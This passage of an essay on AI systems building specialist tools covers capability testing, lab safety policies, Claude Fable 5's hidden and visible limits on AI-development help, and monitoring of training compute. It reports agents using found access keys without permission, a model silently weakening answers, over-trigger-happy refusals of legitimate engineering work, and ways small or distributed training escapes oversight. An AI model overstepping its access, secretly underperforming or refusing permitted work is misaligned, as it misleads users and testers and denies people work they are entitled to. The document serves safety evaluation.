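More recent evidence helps show where c might be small. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, discusses the early PostTrainBench results in *ImportAI 449*, a 2026 issue of his newsletter. He predicts that within two years AI systems will be able to find an open model and improve it for a given objective by themselves. He expects many short-lived, custom-made AI systems to follow. If he is right, skills that require only a suitable open model and some public data may not stay missing for long.

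The same issue describes a much harder case, in which Meta, the World Resources Institute and the University of Maryland trained a model to estimate forest height from satellite images. They started with DINOv3, an existing vision model, but also had to collect and clean laser measurements from aircraft, align them with the images, and design a loss function that changed during training. Clark takes this as a sign that it may take quite a while for frontier language models to match the full range of specialised vision models.

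A builder could download DINOv3 in minutes, so borrowing a base model removes one part of c. The builder would still need accurate tree heights from many kinds of forest, and skill at writing training code would not supply them for places where survey aircraft have never flown. AI systems that are good at building tools can therefore still have uneven abilities, because some tools are much harder to make than others.

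### Narayanan and Kapoor on slow adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy and society slowly, even if its abilities improve quickly. Slides by Narayanan, published by the World Bank, divide the process into invention of new methods, innovation in products, and diffusion through society, and each stage has limits on its speed. For example, diffusion may be slow because companies have to reorganise their work around a new technology, as factories did when they switched to electricity.

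Narayanan illustrates this with figures on generative AI in the United States. About 40% of adults were using it, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. He estimates the resulting increase in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points.

Narayanan argues that AI can no longer progress by learning from the internet and now has to learn by doing, as self-driving cars did over decades. If a skill takes years of real-world practice, an AI system that builds a tool for it will need those years too, unless someone has already collected the experience or a simulator can replace it.

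The other claim concerns what happens once a skill exists. Suppose a hospital takes three years to approve and introduce a new diagnostic tool. If tool building makes development 24 times faster, cutting it from two years to one month, patients get the tool after about three years instead of five, a reduction of only about 40%.

Slow adoption gives less protection against deliberate misuse. A criminal who wants to break into a company's computers doesn't have to wait for an institution's approval or for an industry to reorganise. Some dangerous projects depend on slow steps, such as obtaining materials or building equipment, but others need only software. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore stronger for economic change than for harms that a small group could cause.

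*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* casts doubt on whether anyone can predict AI's effects from its abilities alone. It notes that the popularity of AI companions and the harm from flattering chatbots surprised most observers, while widely predicted election manipulation did not materialise. A forecast of when AI will gain each missing skill could therefore leave out the skill that turns out to matter. This weakens both the argument that AI's uneven abilities limit its risk and confident forecasts that tool building will remove that limit.

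*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, points out that Narayanan and Kapoor present their scenario as the median outcome, not as a certainty. They also say that their account of how people and AI will divide work doesn't apply to superintelligent AI, an idea they regard as incoherent in its usual form. Much of their disagreement with Bostrom is therefore about whether it makes sense to plan for a system with the superpowers he describes.

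### Testing what a system could build

Developers and independent testers check models for dangerous abilities before release. If they only ask a model to do a dangerous task directly, they measure its native skill, and a model that fails might still be able to build a tool that passes. On the promoter task, the model would have scored no better than guessing if tested alone.

A test with unlimited help has the opposite problem. If experts give the model a cleaned dataset, a working training script and advice whenever it gets stuck, most of the skill behind a successful tool may have come from the experts. The full recipes in the redshift experiment created this problem.

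A useful test therefore has to state what the model may use. Take an invented dangerous task on which an attacker needs a success rate of at least 40%:

| Conditions | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 5% |
| Ten hours, one processor, public data, no human help | 45% |
| The same, with expert advice and prepared data | 85% |

The first test misses the danger, and the last could lead testers to think that an ordinary user would succeed 85% of the time. The middle test comes closest to showing what someone with modest resources and little expertise could do, though a different budget would be appropriate for testing what a company or a government could do.

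PostTrainBench shows that such conditions are practical, but it gives agents unlimited use of the target test. A real attacker may not have such a reliable evaluator, and building one could be the hardest part. A safety test that supplies the evaluator can therefore make c look smaller than it is.

Testers also need enough attempts. Suppose each ten-hour session independently has a 10% chance of producing a working tool. Five sessions would all fail 59% of the time, so a tester who ran only five might conclude that the model can't build the tool. Twenty sessions would produce at least one working tool 88% of the time, though the tester would still have to recognise it. Reaching a 95% chance of at least one success would take 29 sessions. These would cost about $1,600 in total at $50 to $60 each, which is roughly what Claude Opus 4.6's runs on PostTrainBench cost.

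Even a careful test result can go out of date while the system being tested stays the same. If someone releases a better open model for a dangerous subject, a system that failed to build a specialist tool in March might succeed in April. Testers could record which base models and datasets were available, then repeat the test when an important new one appears.

Testing tool building is itself risky, because the agent needs internet access, computing power and many hours without supervision. Rank and colleagues found that agents had used access keys they came across, without permission, to generate training data. They recommend careful sandboxing, which means limiting what an agent can reach outside the test. But a strict sandbox can block public data that an attacker could use, so testers may have to download a fixed copy in advance.

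### How safety policies treat tools and training

AI companies' safety policies already cover parts of this problem. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy told testers to consider what a realistic attacker could add through fine-tuning, expert prompts and software around the model. It also called for a new full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for tests with the best available harnesses and with versions of the model that rarely refuse.

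Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI deliberately fine-tuned the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and then tested it. The results show how capable skilled people could make the model, but not what the model could build by itself, or whether it could train a separate specialist that is better than both the original and the fine-tuned version.

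Both policies also include a category for AI systems that do AI research, but its thresholds are high. Anthropic's 2024 policy, for instance, set one at fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. A model could fall far short of this and still fine-tune an existing biology model in an afternoon. If testers measure biology and AI research separately, both results may look safe even though the model is dangerous when it combines the two skills. Testers would catch this by letting the model build tools during the biology test.

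### Refusals of AI development work

Some developers try to restrict AI development work as well as test for it. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model's 319-page system card, a document about its abilities and safety, described limits on help with frontier AI development. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the limits made the model's answers less effective without telling the user. Requests about cybersecurity and biology, by contrast, were openly sent to a weaker model.

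Anthropic estimated that the hidden limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After a day of criticism, the company apologised and said it would make the limits visible. Willison (2026) welcomed the change but argued that Anthropic should drop this category of refusals.

The hidden limits made tool building especially hard to measure. If an agent writes poor training code, a tester can't tell whether the model lacks the skill or is holding it back, and might report a large c for a model that could build the tool quickly without the limits. When a model visibly refuses, the tester at least knows that the result doesn't measure its full ability.

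Visible refusals still complicate tests. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, Anthropic's classifiers screened prompts about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI model engineering. In Anthropic's own apps, including Claude Code, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered flagged prompts. API users got a refusal unless they chose to send flagged prompts to Opus 4.8.

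Having Opus 4.8 answer the questions that Fable 5 refused could change scores a lot. Vals AI, a company that tests models, scored Fable 5 at 93.18% on graduate-level science questions with Opus 4.8's answers included, and at 55.56% with refusals counted as failures, so at least 37% of the questions must have gone to Opus 4.8. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks, and Opus 4.8 sometimes took over partway through.

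A tool-building result is especially hard to interpret when the model changes during the task. For example, if Fable 5 chose the training method and Opus 4.8 wrote the code, testers could not tell from the finished tool what either model could build alone. Claude Code recorded the change in a separate log entry, not in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find it.

Neither Goldman nor *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports any such refusals on PostTrainBench, even though agents there do nothing but AI model engineering. Anthropic aimed the limits at frontier work, such as building the infrastructure that trains large models, while PostTrainBench uses only small models. Its tasks might still set off a classifier by mistake. Anthropic said users could see more false alarms while it refined the system, and Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined the company, called its safeguards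 "a little too trigger-happy".

Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead work on an AI scientist at Anthropic, complained that the limits could weaken the model's help with AI for cancer or Alzheimer's research. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while hindering others. Anthropic argued that the limits avoid helping the people most willing to break its rules. A classifier that recognises training code can't easily tell a useful medical model from a dangerous biological one, because the two may need nearly the same script.

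### Where other people can see the building

A developer can monitor requests for help with training when it runs the model on its own servers, but not when people run an open-weight model themselves. This is a serious limit because some open-weight models are good at building tools. On PostTrainBench, for example, Kimi K3 did almost as well as Claude Opus 4.8.

Companies that train models for customers receive the training examples and produce the finished model, so they could search the data for dangerous material and test the model before handing it over. They could also notice one customer training many versions on the same subject. But a builder with an open base model and its own processor doesn't need these companies, and private customers may have good reasons not to share their data.

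Providers of rented processors see less of the content, but they know how many processors a customer uses and for how long. That information could reveal a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, which would occupy a thousand H100s for about a month. It would hardly help with small jobs, because a ten-minute fine-tuning run on one processor looks like countless harmless ones. Even a final training run on the scale of AlphaFold 2 would need only 16 H100s for five or six days.

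Large training runs may also become harder to detect. Clark describes Covenant-72B, a language model with 72 billion weights that about 20 separate participants trained together over the internet. Each participant used eight B200 processors, and anyone with suitable equipment could join. By the 6ND rule, training on 1.1 trillion tokens took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly half of 10²⁴. A cloud company that rented processors to one participant might have seen only eight in use.

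Covenant-72B shows that a limit on the number of processors per customer could miss a large specialist. It is not an example of secret frontier training, because the project was public and the model's quality was close to that of one Meta released in 2023. For smaller specialists, the harness may be the most informative place to look, because an operator can log the files an agent downloads, the training jobs it starts and the models it runs afterwards. Those logs help only if the operator wants to prevent misuse, so they don't help when an attacker runs their own agent.
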